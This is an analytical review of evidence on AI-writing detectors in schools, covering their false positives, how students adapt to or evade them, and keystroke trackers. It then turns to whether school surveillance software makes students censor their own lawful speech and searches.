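The second row matters most for students who write their own essays and then ask a chatbot to polish them. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent, although the ideas and first drafts came from people. The edits may have been more than light, because the instructions didn't limit the model to correcting grammar and also asked it to make the text sound more human. These flags are nearly all false positives if the teacher allows AI polishing, but correct if she forbids it. She can't tell from the score alone whether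 a student used a chatbot to polish an essay or to write it.

The results are much better for people who used no AI. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, though with that sample size the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Northern Illinois University describes a similar test by Bloomberg, in which GPTZero and another detector, Copyleaks, wrongly flagged 1 to 2 percent of 500 essays written before generative AI. Even a 1 percent rate would produce many false accusations if every college used a detector. A CUNY Graduate Center page cites an estimate of 223,500 wrongly flagged essays a year among American first-year students alone.

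Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent theology abstracts but only 2 percent of recent chemistry abstracts, and Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors are uneven across subjects. They don't treat the flags on recent originals as errors, since some of the writers may have used AI. But if Pangram tended to misclassify theologians' prose, it should also have flagged some of the 74 older theology abstracts, and it flagged none. It seems more likely that recent theologians used more AI than chemists did, or that theologians' style has changed since 2015.

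The sample also limits what the study can show about schools, because published abstracts are short, formal and often edited by several people, while a 15-year-old's essay may be none of these.

### Non-native writers in 2023 and since

The best-known evidence against detectors is now more than three years old. In 2023, Stanford researchers tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, put the figure for native speakers' essays below 10 percent. They attribute the difference to vocabulary, since people who know fewer English words write more predictably and these detectors treated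 predictable wording as a sign of AI. The 61 percent figure is still cited without its date. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, uses it as evidence that detectors have failed.

Later tests don't support a single number for detectors' bias against non-native speakers. Park and colleagues had access to 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original form and as revised by a professional editor. They ran 13 publicly available research detectors on both versions. Among manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they assume people wrote without AI, the false positive rate depended almost entirely on the detector. Four detectors that measure how predictable a text is flagged nearly every original, and two classifiers flagged about 90 percent. Three detectors flagged between 17 and 25 percent, and the remaining four flagged less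 than 1 percent.

These rates say little about the software that schools buy, since the study included no commercial detectors. It also had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, so it can't show whether non-native writers fare worse. A detector that flags everything probably has a badly chosen threshold, and one that flags almost nothing in a collection of human writing might miss AI writing as well. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

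An editor's changes lowered one detector's false positive rate from 17 to 8 percent but raised another's from 25 to 32 percent. The original and edited versions had the same author and content, so the new wording must have changed the scores. A student hoping to seem more human to a detector by improving her English would therefore need to know which one her teacher uses.

### A model of a writer who knows about the detector

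Jagadeesan and colleagues worked out mathematically how a writer would respond to a detector if she cared about the quality of her text, her effort and the risk of a penalty. They extended Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification by letting the writer choose how much work to give to a language model.

1. She gives the language model a share α of the work. If α is 0 she writes everything, and if α is 1 she uses only machine text. In between, the draft m is a weighted average of the two, m = αℓ + (1 − α)h, where h describes the text she would write alone and ℓ describes the machine's.
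2. She can clean the draft, which the paper calls post-processing. This means reducing the trait that the detector looks for, such as certain stock phrases. Turning the draft m into a final text z costs her C(m, z).
3. The detector measures the trait in the final text, z₁, and flags the text if z₁ is above a threshold ν. A flag brings a penalty β.
4. The work she does herself costs effort, γ(1 − α).

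If Q(z) is the quality of the final text, the writer chooses α and z to get the highest value of

U = Q(z) − β·1[z₁ > ν] − γ(1 − α) − C(m, z),

where 1[z₁ > ν] equals 1 if the detector flags the text and 0 if it doesn't. The model assumes that machine text has more of the detected trait than the writer's own text, and that cleaning isn't worth the trouble unless there is a penalty to avoid.

A detector can make a student use the machine more, as an invented example shows (the numbers aren't from the paper). Suppose the trait is the number of stock phrases per page, and each one lowers the quality of an essay by 1. The student's own text has one per page and the machine's has three, but the machine's argument is better by 0.5. Writing the essay herself takes 1 unit of effort. Cleaning takes 2 units for going through the essay, whoever wrote it, plus 0.5 for each stock phrase per page that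 she removes.

| | Own text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality from stock phrases | −1 | −3 |
| Better argument | 0 | +0.5 |
| Effort of writing | −1 | 0 |
| **Worth with no detector** | **−2** | **−2.5** |
| Worth if flagged, with a penalty of 5 | −7 | −7.5 |
| Cost of removing all stock phrases | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| **Worth after cleaning, with no flag** | **−3.5** | **−3** |

With no detector, she writes the essay herself, because her own text is worth −2 to her and the machine's is worth −2.5. If a detector would flag both texts, she is better off cleaning whichever one she hands in. The machine text's stock phrases are then a disadvantage only because she has to remove two more per page than from her own text, which lowers its value by only 1. The cleaned machine text is worth −3 and her own cleaned text −3.5, so she switches to the machine.

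A harsher penalty wouldn't change her mind. She escapes it by cleaning, so she makes the same choice whether the penalty is 5 or 500. (If it were below 1, she would write the essay herself and accept the flag.)

This result depends on three assumptions. The detector has to flag the student's own text too, or she would hand it in unchanged and keep her −2. The trait has to make an essay worse, so that removing it improves the machine text. The effort of cleaning has to rise more slowly than quality falls. In the example, going from one stock phrase per page to three lowers the quality by 2 but adds only 1 to the effort of cleaning.

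Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that a detector can't increase anyone's use of AI if cleaning is impossible, or if the detected trait makes a text better, as polish does. They proved the same for a third case, roughly when removing a little more of the trait is never easier in a draft that started with more of it. The example doesn't meet this third condition, because going through the essay takes the student 2 units of effort however many stock phrases it has.

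The model also assumes that cleaning takes the same effort for human and machine text with equal amounts of the trait, and that writers know exactly where the threshold is. Students rarely know this. A student who wrongly believes that her own style will trigger a flag may act as if it would, so rumours about detectors could have this effect even if the detectors were accurate. However, the theorem proves only that some possible writer would use more AI, and does not estimate how many real writers would.

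### Worse essays with fewer flags

A detector can lower the quality of an essay even when it makes the student use less AI. Suppose the machine's argument is better by 4 instead of 0.5, cleaning is impossible, and the detector allows up to 1.5 stock phrases per page. With no detector, the student hands in machine text with a quality of −3 + 4 = 1. With the detector, she can give the machine only a quarter of the work, and the quality drops to −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. If a detector flags polished writing instead, writers may add typos on purpose.

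Such a drop in quality would be bad for a scientific journal, but it might not be for a school. The model doesn't include learning, and a student may learn more from writing a weaker essay herself than from handing in a better one.

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that access to a language model never reduces how much of the detected trait appears in a writer's final text, and that adding a detector never increases it. In the example with the table, the student's essay goes from one stock phrase per page to none, while she goes from using no AI to using it for everything. A school that judged its detector by the number of flags would count this as a success.

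To see whether real writing shows such a rise and fall, the researchers looked at abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work. They sampled 3,000 abstracts from each month between 2013 and 2025, repeated the sampling five times, and compared nine overlapping three-year windows. For each window, they picked the 100 words whose frequency changed most between the first and second years, then used a language model to separate words that reflect writing style from words tied to a research topic. A word counted as rising and falling if its peak frequency was at least 1.5 times its starting frequency, its final frequency was at least 5 percent below the peak, and it didn't reverse direction too many times in between.

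In the window from October 2022 to September 2025, an average of 26.4 style words became more common and then less common. No earlier window had an average above 0.6. The number of topic words with this pattern was 9.2, within the earlier range of 3.8 to 10.2, so the change is specific to style. The rise is surely due in large part to ChatGPT. The fall is consistent with writers starting to avoid words that readers had learned to associate with chatbots, but newer language models may also use those words less, and Jagadeesan and colleagues don't claim to have separated the two causes. The writers were scientists, and the data don't show whether a detector ever checked their abstracts.

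### When a detector deters

Universities have good reason to want some check on students' use of AI. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, reports on research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE. The research, which drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, found that students can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard by using AI, with little engagement of their own. In the American survey behind CDT's *Hand in Hand*, 71 percent of teachers said that students' use of AI gave them the extra burden of working out whether work was the student's own, according to Education Week (2025).

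Detectors catch a lot of AI text that nobody has tried to disguise. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged 97 percent of the abstracts that a model had written from scratch and none of the older human ones. A teacher who relied only on her own impression might miss more AI text, and might also wrongly suspect honest students.

In the model, a detector can also deter a student from handing in machine text. Suppose writing subtracts 1.8 instead of 1 from the value of the student's own text in the table, perhaps because she has a part-time job. Her own text is now worth −2.8, so without a detector she hands in the machine text, worth −2.5. If a detector would flag the machine text but not her own, she has to choose between cleaned machine text, still worth −3, and her own text at −2.8, so she writes the essay herself.

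The results on older texts suggest that this is the usual situation with the better commercial detectors, since they seldom flag people who write without AI. The backfiring in the earlier example happens only when a student's own writing would trigger a flag, or the student thinks it would. But deterrence also depends on cleaning taking effort, and rewriting software has made it easy. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions of their abstracts through one commercial rewriting tool, the detectors flagged at most 4 percent of them. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still said the same thing, so a student who relied on such a tool might avoid a flag but lose marks for the content.

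There is little direct evidence on whether detectors deter students from using AI. *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities about using AI for writing, and identifies 23 ways in which they justified it. One justification was that they would face no consequences. A student described having "a guilty conscience" but handing in the work because she knew she wouldn't get into trouble. A credible detector might remove that excuse, but it would leave 22 others, including the most common, that the assignment was only busywork. Another student kept using AI under a strict ban and said the ban only made her feel conflicted.

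The interviews can't show how many students stop using AI because of detectors, because Kim and colleagues recruited only people who used AI for writing at least sometimes. A student who had given it up for fear of a detector wouldn't have qualified. A better test would randomly assign some sections of a course to use a detector, then compare what students in those sections and the others can write under supervision.

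### Plainer prose and pre-checked essays

Many students now test their essays before their teachers can. To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI*, a Wall Street Journal column from 2025, describes a 21-year-old at Northeastern University who says he never uses AI to write. He still runs every essay through a detector and rewrites whatever it flags until the score is low. More than 500,000 people a week, most of them students, were using the AI and plagiarism checker from Grammarly, a company that sells writing software. Grammarly's head of education said that students were spending a lot of extra time rewriting to sound human. Her company profits from this worry, but Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, which draws on interviews with a dozen students and 11 teachers, had already reported something similar. Undergraduates said that the effort of defending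 their work made the learning experience worse. Some were afraid to use ordinary grammar checkers, which their courses may well have allowed.

Checking work with a detector before submitting it doesn't reliably protect students. A student at Fordham University told the Journal that her own check had flagged only some quotations from a book, while her professor's detector flagged a sentence she had written. A 16-year-old who tried five detectors on one English paper got results ranging from high confidence that AI had written parts of it to no chance, and stopped using them.

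Students who use AI also run their work through detectors before submitting it. Some of Kim and colleagues' interviewees had paraphrased AI-generated text and considered the result their own, but still checked it with a detector to reduce the chance of getting caught. So a teacher can't conclude much about whether a student used AI from learning that she checked her essay beforehand.

Less is known about what students change when they rewrite. Jacobs reports in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* that some of the strongest writers tone down their style. In one of her examples, a checker preinstalled on a school laptop flagged an essay about a Kurt Vonnegut story. According to the Journal's column, long sentences, many adjectives, dashes and words such as "delve" may set off a detector. The evidence that students avoid these features comes from reporters and teachers,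 who tend to hear from students with a complaint. Researchers could check it fairly easily by comparing essays from before and after a school bought a detector, the way Jagadeesan and colleagues compared abstracts.

It is also unclear whether plainer prose is safer. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher (correlations of roughly 0.3), which would support the advice to write simply. But they calculated this from human and AI versions together, so it may largely reflect how often language models use such words. In the 2023 Stanford test, detectors seemed to flag non-native writers because of their limited vocabulary. A student who replaces unusual words with common ones might not reduce her risk of being flagged, and she may make her essay worse.

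*AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI* (Maye, 2026) describes a student who started using generative AI only after hearing that dashes trigger detectors. She ran her writing through AI tools to see whether it would register as AI-written. This resembles the model's prediction, except that she used AI to check her text, while the writer in the model has AI do the work. The difference is small, though, if the tool that finds a suspicious sentence also offers to replace it.

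Some companies sell both AI detection and rewriting. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, reports that apps scan students' work before submission and let them rewrite the passages that look like AI. Even honest students often pay 10 to 20 dollars a month for such tools. If the app does the rewriting, it adds machine text to an honest student's essay that had none. According to the University of Kentucky, some detectors now also estimate whether someone has used a rewriting tool on a text, so using the app may itself get the essay flagged.

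### Drafts and version histories as proof

A student who can't disprove a score can try to show how she wrote the essay. Google Docs and similar programs automatically save earlier versions of a document, and one pupil in the Journal's column cleared himself by showing his teacher this history. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that some schools require flagged students to produce drafts or version histories to avoid failing. A student who drafts on paper, or who writes in one program and pastes the text into another, therefore takes a risk, because she may have no record to show.

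Gaba and De Cristofaro studied 3,789 Reddit posts about AI and schoolwork, most from 2023 and 2024. Detectors came up in 32 percent of posts in student communities and 20 percent of those in teacher communities. Some students who had never been flagged feared that a flag would ruin their grades. One person had shown a teacher the document's version history and wasn't believed. One teacher argued that it was enough to prove that the student hadn't written an essay, without proving that AI had. People with grievances are probably more likely to post, and only 204 of the posts came from student communities, so the percentages don't describe students in general.

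Version histories have also become easier to fake. The Star describes apps that enter machine text into a document slowly, so that the record looks as if a person typed it. Each of these apps makes genuine histories slightly less convincing, which hurts honest students too.

Companies have responded by keeping more detailed records of how students write. Grammarly built a tool that reports which parts of a document a student typed, pasted or produced with AI, and the student can give this report to a teacher. According to the Journal, Grammarly built the tool after the University of North Georgia put a student on academic probation. That student said she had used Grammarly only to correct her spelling and grammar.

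### Students who know their keystrokes are recorded

Process trackers might free students from worrying about style, because a teacher can look at how the work was produced instead of how it sounds. But they also record students while they practise. The best recent evidence on how students react comes from programming rather than essay writing. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, surveyed an introductory programming course at an American university that required students to install a process tracker called Provena. Of the 158 students enrolled, 73 gave usable answers.

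| Statement | Students who agreed |
|---|---|
| I would be happy to keep using it, if it had no bugs | 70% |
| It made grading fairer | 67% |
| I understand what data it collects | 56% |
| It deters me from getting unauthorised help | 51% |
| It deters other students | 37% |
| I worry that it might misread my normal habits as suspicious | 50% |
| I felt pressure from the recording | 22% |
| It made me less willing to experiment or make mistakes | 14% |

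The statements are paraphrases. Most of these students didn't mind the recording, and some liked having proof in case anyone accused them. Far more of them worried about a misunderstanding than about being watched. That fits the view that people object to automated judgment mainly when they expect it to ignore context.

About half of the students who answered said that the tracker deterred them. This is some of the better evidence that such tools can deter, especially as the instructors weren't using the tracker to accuse anyone. One student said that retyping an AI answer was so tedious that learning the material seemed like less work. However, the students were reporting on their own behaviour, and the study had no similar class without a tracker. Sixty percent thought their classmates used unauthorised help at least somewhat often. Fewer than half of the class answered, so the sample may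 also lean towards students who liked the tool. One of the researchers designed the tracker.

Students reacted to what they thought Provena did, and they were often wrong. Some believed that it only counted keystrokes. One of them said he had felt no pressure because he didn't know it recorded anything else. A few of these students typed meaningless characters to reach the number they thought was required. There was a minimum, worth 10 percent of each homework grade, but its purpose was to catch faulty recordings.

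Others changed their habits for the worse. One said she would try to make her programming less messy, and another felt she had to be right the first time. But an instructor had told the class that code typed from top to bottom with little editing was one sign of copying. A record of honest work usually shows trial and error, which is also how beginners learn to program. A student who hides her mistakes to seem honest therefore looks more suspicious and may learn less. Only 14 percent said they had become less willing to experiment, so this may be a problem for a minority. A teacher could reduce it by telling the class that messy work is normal.

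Tran and colleagues suggest telling students what the tracker records but not the exact warning signs, so that they can't plan around them. This might not reassure everyone, since one student said it was stressful not to know what looked suspicious. Letting students check their own records doesn't necessarily help either. In an earlier course described by Tran and colleagues, students could test their own keystroke files for signs of plagiarism, but the check flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with code that the teacher had told everyone to paste in.

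Writers can use keystroke records to look back at how they worked, not just as evidence. *IRIS* (2026) presents software that turns these records into an interactive history of a document. A student might see that she spent an hour polishing an introduction she later deleted. She has less reason to tidy up her drafts if nobody else will see the recording.

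## Self-censorship on monitored devices

Self-censorship means withholding lawful speech, searches or ideas for fear of being observed. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when surveillance causes it. A student whose school laptop scans her messages and searches may decide not to write or look something up at all, whereas a student who knows that a tracker records her drafts may tidy them up but still writes the essay.

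Students also hold back, or seem to, for other reasons. If scanning stops a boy from sending threats to a classmate, it has deterred a harmful act, which is partly why the school bought it. A girl who deletes an unkind joke from a shared document because she thinks better of it is using ordinary discretion, and would probably do the same without the software. Another girl who waits until she gets home to read about contraception on her own phone has moved the search to a private device. She would be censoring herself if she decided not to look at all because the school might find out.

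School rules complicate the definition of self-censorship. Playing games is lawful, but few people would call it censorship when pupils stop playing them in lessons. Web filters are a separate problem, because a student who runs into a blocked page has tried to read it. According to The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Is More Pervasive than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025), about 70 percent of teachers and students said that filters get in the way of assignments, but this figure doesn't show how much students avoid on their own.

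The argument that monitoring does harm through self-censorship has four steps:

1. Students know that their school monitors them.
2. They expect that some lawful things they write or search for could cost them something.
3. They therefore withhold some of those things.
4. Withholding them harms their learning.

The evidence is good for the first step, mixed for the second, weak for the third and almost absent for the fourth.

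### What students know

Most students know that their school does some monitoring, and the share who said so was higher in CDT's 2025 survey than in 2021, when it was 77 percent. They seem to know less about what the monitoring covers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy nonprofit, commissioned a survey of 502 teenagers in October 2022. K-12 Dive reports that 87 percent knew of some surveillance technology at their school, but while 62 percent mentioned video cameras, only 49 percent mentioned monitoring software on school devices.

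Schools often tell families about monitoring in a form that comes with the laptop. In CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022), 78 percent of students with a school device remembered signing a form for it. Of those, 39 percent remembered the form explaining how the school would track them online.

Students censor themselves according to how closely they believe they are watched, whether or not they are right. A pupil who thinks nobody scans her chats will write freely, while another may hold back because she imagines teachers reading every word, even if her school only logs when she signs in.

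### What students expect to happen

CDT has asked several times whether monitoring got anyone into trouble. The table shows answers from students and teachers who said their school uses monitoring. The later figures come from CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023) and *Out of Step* (2025), which covers the 2024 survey, and from Laird and colleagues.

| Survey year | Trouble over something online (students' reports) | Trouble over something online (teachers' reports) | Police contact (students' reports) | Police contact (teachers' reports) |
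|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46% | not comparable | 22% | 44% |
| 2023 | 42% | 52% | 26% | 38% |
| 2024 | 45% | 49% | 20% | 24% |
| 2025 | 39% | 51% | 18% | about 25% |

Students answered for themselves "or another student", and teachers answered for anyone at their school, so these figures are not the shares of students who got into trouble. If the police visited one pupil in a school of 1,000 and everyone heard about it, all 1,000 could truthfully answer yes. In 2022, the students' question about police covered contact from "a police officer or other adult" over a possible crime, but its wording later changed. Even so, the fall in teachers' reports of police contact is large.

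Hearing about one case may be enough to make a student self-censor, but it matters what the case was about, and much of the trouble had little to do with lawful speech. In 2023, CDT asked the students who reported trouble what had caused it. Fifty-five percent mentioned a website that the school found inappropriate, 37 percent being off task, 35 percent bullying or harassment, and 35 percent something written in an email or chat that the school found inappropriate. Because 42 percent of students at monitored schools reported trouble, that last group is about 15 percent of all students at those schools, and some of their messages may have been threats. The most common reasons for police contact were possible threats to others (45 percent), illegal substances (43 percent) and guns (36 percent). A student with an unpopular opinion about immigration learns little from these cases about whether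 it is safe to write it down.

Monitoring has also harmed students over lawful speech. In the 2023 survey, 19 percent of students at monitored schools said that monitoring had revealed their own or another student's LGBTQ+ identity without consent. The figure was 13 percent the year before and 12 percent the year after. K-12 Dive also describes CDT research in which school staff, alerted that students were messaging off task, shared the private messages in front of the class. Students who have seen that happen have a reason to keep their messages bland, even if they would never expect police involvement.

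*Digital Dystopia* (Marlow, Greytak and colleagues, 2023) reports that 27 percent of teenagers in the ACLU survey were concerned that schools could use surveillance to discipline them or their friends, 22 percent that schools could share the information with law enforcement, and 21 percent that it could identify students seeking reproductive health care. No single negative consequence worried a majority, but three quarters of the teenagers worried about at least one, according to Tennessee Firefly.

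### The "true thoughts" figures

The best-known evidence that students censor themselves comes from CDT's June 2021 survey, which asked whether they agreed that they do not share their "true thoughts or ideas" because what they do online "is being monitored". Reports put agreement at 53, 58 or 60 percent, all based on the same answers.

The *Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides*, which present that survey, report that 53 percent of all 420 students agreed, as did 58 percent of the 319 who said that their school uses monitoring. BestColleges' *Students on School-Issued Devices Are Under Constant Surveillance* (2021) uses the 53 percent figure. CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021) rounds the 58 percent to "six in ten", which is probably where THE Journal (2021) got its 60 percent. The right figure for students at monitored schools is 58 percent, which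 includes those who only somewhat agreed.

CDT asked again in May and June 2022. Of 348 students at monitored schools, 48 percent agreed, down ten points. The share who said they were more careful about what they searched for hardly changed, going from 80 to 78 percent. But the statement had also changed, and Education Week (2022) quotes the new version as giving the reason that what students do online "may be monitored". This wording could have raised agreement, because students who were unsure about monitoring could more easily accept it, or lowered agreement, because possible monitoring is a weaker reason to keep quiet.

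Students with learning differences were more likely than others to say they held back (60 percent compared with 45 percent), and boys were more likely than girls (56 percent compared with 42 percent). The rate was also higher among the 48 students with physical disabilities, at 67 percent.

The monitoring sections of CDT's published results for 2023, 2024 and 2025 don't include the statement about hiding true thoughts. The latest figure, that half of students hide them, therefore dates from spring 2022, before most of the fall in reported police contact and before students could type their questions into ChatGPT.

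### What the agreement is worth

Most reports of CDT's 2021 survey leave out its rough comparison group of 101 students who said that their school didn't monitor or that they didn't know whether it did. Here are the shares of each group who agreed with the five paraphrased statements about monitoring.

| Statement | School monitors (319 students) | No or not sure (101 students) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
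| I don't share my true thoughts because of monitoring | 58% | 36% | 22 |
| Schools should keep students off inappropriate sites on school devices | 81% | 63% | 18 |
| I'm more careful about searches when monitored | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Monitoring students' own devices in school hours is unfair | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Monitoring school devices is unfair | 39% | 35% | 4 |

More than a third of the students who reported no monitoring at school still said that monitoring stopped them sharing their thoughts. They may have been thinking of parents or technology companies. If these students were a fair comparison, school monitoring would account for about 22 of the 58 percentage points. Because the groups are small, sampling error alone means the true gap between them could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points.

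The two groups probably aren't comparable, though. Students who reported monitoring were also 18 points more likely to agree that schools should keep students off inappropriate sites, which is nearly as big a gap on a question unrelated to self-censorship. The comparison group seems to have been less inclined to agree with statements in general. Most of them had said they were unsure whether their school monitored, and when asked which uses of monitoring were appropriate, 15 percent of them chose "not sure", compared with 3 percent of the other students. So the effect of school monitoring on agreement may be much smaller than 22 points.

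The statement is also leading, because it supplies both a behaviour and its cause. A student who keeps her real opinions off school email out of ordinary discretion may agree because it sounds roughly true, and a student who shares hers with friends on her phone every evening may do the same. When CDT asked students in their own words why monitoring made them uncomfortable, or would make them uncomfortable, 29 percent of the 135 answers mentioned a breach of privacy and 24 percent described it as creepy or like being watched. Only 8 percent mentioned an effect on what students do online.

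The 80 percent figure from the question about searches doesn't measure how much lawful searching students give up. Being careful could equally mean avoiding an article on depression or avoiding pornography, which schools are supposed to discourage.

Both sponsors campaign against this kind of monitoring, which affects how they present the answers more than the answers themselves. CDT's *Hidden Harms*, a summary of the 2022 survey, changes the statement about not sharing thoughts to one about not being "comfortable" expressing them. These claims differ because many people speak up while feeling uncomfortable. CDT also publishes results that don't help its case, such as the same survey's finding that only 29 percent of students thought it unfair for schools to monitor the devices they provide.

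### A lower estimate from the ACLU

The ACLU's results suggest that far fewer students would bring up self-censorship on their own. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 14- to 18-year-olds a few months after CDT's 2022 survey. According to the ACLU, 17 percent were concerned that school surveillance limits what they say online, and 24 percent were concerned that it limits the resources they feel they can access.

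The difference between 17 and 48 percent is probably mostly due to the questions. The ACLU asked about concerns, while CDT asked students whether they agreed with a description of themselves. A student can hold back without being concerned about it, so 17 percent may be too low, and 48 percent is probably too high. The 24 percent is hard to interpret because "limits" could refer to a filter or to fear. The survey also covered surveillance in general, including corridor cameras, which have no obvious effect on what students type.

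Marlow and colleagues found that 40 percent of the teenagers felt "safe" because of surveillance and 34 percent "protected", while 14 percent felt "anxious" and 13 percent "paranoid". They present the first two figures as a possible false sense of security, but take the anxious students at their word. They may be right that the technology doesn't make schools safer, but a survey of feelings can't establish that. The report's focus groups included over three dozen students, some of whom described keeping personal matters from teachers. That evidence concerns asking for help more than expressing opinions or searching online.

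### Adults after the Snowden revelations

Studies of adults come closer to measuring behaviour. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, and millions of people learned how much of the internet the agency could watch. If surveillance discourages lawful reading, people should have read less afterwards about topics that might look suspicious.

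*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested for self-censorship among Wikipedia readers. Penney took the terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and found 48 matching articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The articles had over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Reading them is legal, and a student might do so for a politics essay.

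His method is an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In simplified form,

views in month t = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T),

where T is the month of the revelations and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The number b is the original trend, d is the change in the trend, and c is the immediate jump or drop. A study that just compared the averages before and after would miss the possibility that views were already rising or falling.

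Suppose, as an invented example, that the articles start near 2 million views a month and gain 50,000 each month, so the trend line for the months before the news reaches 2.9 million in month 18. If the news breaks that month and views stay at 2 million from then on, the immediate drop is 0.9 million, or 31 percent. But views averaged only 2.45 million over the first 17 months, so comparing the averages before and after the news gives a fall of 18 percent.

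This may explain why accounts of Penney's result differ. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* reports a fall of 20 percent, while *Chilling Effects* (2016), from Citizen Lab, the research institute where Penney was a fellow, reports nearly 30 percent. *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reports an immediate drop of over 30 percent in the fitted lines.

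Penney also asked 415 people online to rate how likely each topic was to raise privacy concerns. Traffic fell more for the topics they rated as more sensitive, as a chilling effect would predict. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* adds that views of a "safer" group of articles, about US government security forces, fell much less.

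An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) raises the main objection, that the Snowden story may have distracted people from terrorism. The timing makes this plausible, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to terrorism two months earlier, and that interest would have faded anyway. The comparison articles don't fully answer the objection. The Snowden story was about an American security agency, so it probably sent some readers to articles about such agencies, which would make the fall in traffic to the terrorism articles look more unusual than it was. The link with privacy ratings is better evidence, unless the topics people rated as sensitive were also the ones most in the news that spring.

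Phone use may also have skewed Penney's results. The Signpost notes that combined counts of mobile and desktop views go back only to 2015. If the older counts missed phones, Penney could have mistaken readers who switched to a phone for readers who stopped reading. But a gradual switch wouldn't produce a sudden drop in one month.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already studied Google searches from around the same date, and Penney borrowed two parts of their method, the government keyword list and the independent raters. The Standard mentions earlier research, apparently theirs, that found a 5 percent drop in searches for sensitive terms. That is far smaller than the drop on Wikipedia, but the same objection about the news applies.

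In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group of adults about government surveillance. She then showed all participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes on Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. Among those who thought most Americans disagreed with them, the reminder made some less willing to speak up, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified. If pupils react similarly, monitoring might mostly silence those who accept it. But participants only said what they would do, and the reminder was about surveillance by a spy agency rather than a teacher.

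These studies make it plausible that monitoring reduces some lawful reading and speech among students. The effect could even be stronger on students than on the adults studied. An adult reading about dirty bombs at home ran almost no risk, while a pupil is logged in under her own name and may know someone who got into trouble because of the software. But the effect could also be weaker, because the adults were reacting to startling news. A pupil who has used a monitored laptop since she was eight has had no such shock and may have stopped thinking about the monitoring.

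### The missing study of students

No study of this kind seems to exist for students. The nearest evidence on monitored schoolwork is Tran and colleagues' survey of programming students, but it too relies on self-reports, and it covers how students did an assignment rather than whether they held back an opinion.

First-hand accounts don't fill the gap in evidence on self-censorship. A high school student quoted in *Hidden Harms* objects that the school's "purpose is to teach me, not to monitor what I'm doing", but doesn't describe holding anything back. Self-censorship is also hard for journalists to document because, unlike a blocked page, a search that a pupil decided against leaves nothing to photograph.

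Researchers could measure self-censorship when a district introduces monitoring software in some schools a year before others. They could use anonymous totals to compare how often pupils in the monitored and unmonitored schools search for lawful but sensitive subjects. They would also need records from before the software arrived, which a web filter may already keep. More cheaply, they could randomly choose some classes in a monitored school to receive a clear explanation of what the software scans. If those pupils' searches changed while the software stayed the same, the change would be due to their beliefs about the monitoring.

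Either study would have to account for searches students make on their phones. In CDT's 2023 survey, 41 percent of students said they use workarounds to avoid monitoring or filtering. The 2024 survey asked only about getting round filters and found that 62 percent had done so in the past school year. Some of these students are just trying to reach games. But a fall in sensitive searches on school laptops would overstate self-censorship if students were making the same searches elsewhere.

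### Whether learning suffers

Self-censorship harms a student's learning only if what she holds back from doing would have taught her something she doesn't learn another way. A student who looks up the history of a terrorist group on her phone instead of her school laptop loses a few minutes, but one whose only computer comes from the school may not look it up at all. Reliance on school devices is the strongest reason to expect harm, and it applies most in poorer districts, where fewer students have their own devices, according to CDT's *Sustained Surveillance*.

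Students with disabilities may be more likely than other students both to censor themselves and to evade monitoring. In 2022, they were more likely to say that they withheld their thoughts. In 2023, 55 percent of students with a formal disability plan used workarounds, compared with 29 percent of those without. The two surveys defined the groups differently, but together they give some reason to think that students who find a way round monitoring may also censor themselves.

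In the 2024 survey, 68 percent of students said a filter had blocked something they needed for an assignment. A student who meets a blocked page can tell her teacher, who may be able to get it unblocked, but if she avoids a topic, her teacher may never know. She might write about a safer subject, get the same mark and learn just as much about writing essays. She would still learn nothing about the question that interested her, and test scores probably wouldn't show that loss.

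BestColleges describes a study by Jason Jabbari and Odis Johnson, who used federal records of more than 6,000 high school students over time. Students at high-surveillance schools had lower mathematics achievement and were less likely to go to college than those at low-surveillance schools. They were also more likely to receive in-school suspensions. Suspensions take students out of class, which could lower their scores even if no one censored themselves. Schools with more serious problems may also buy more surveillance.

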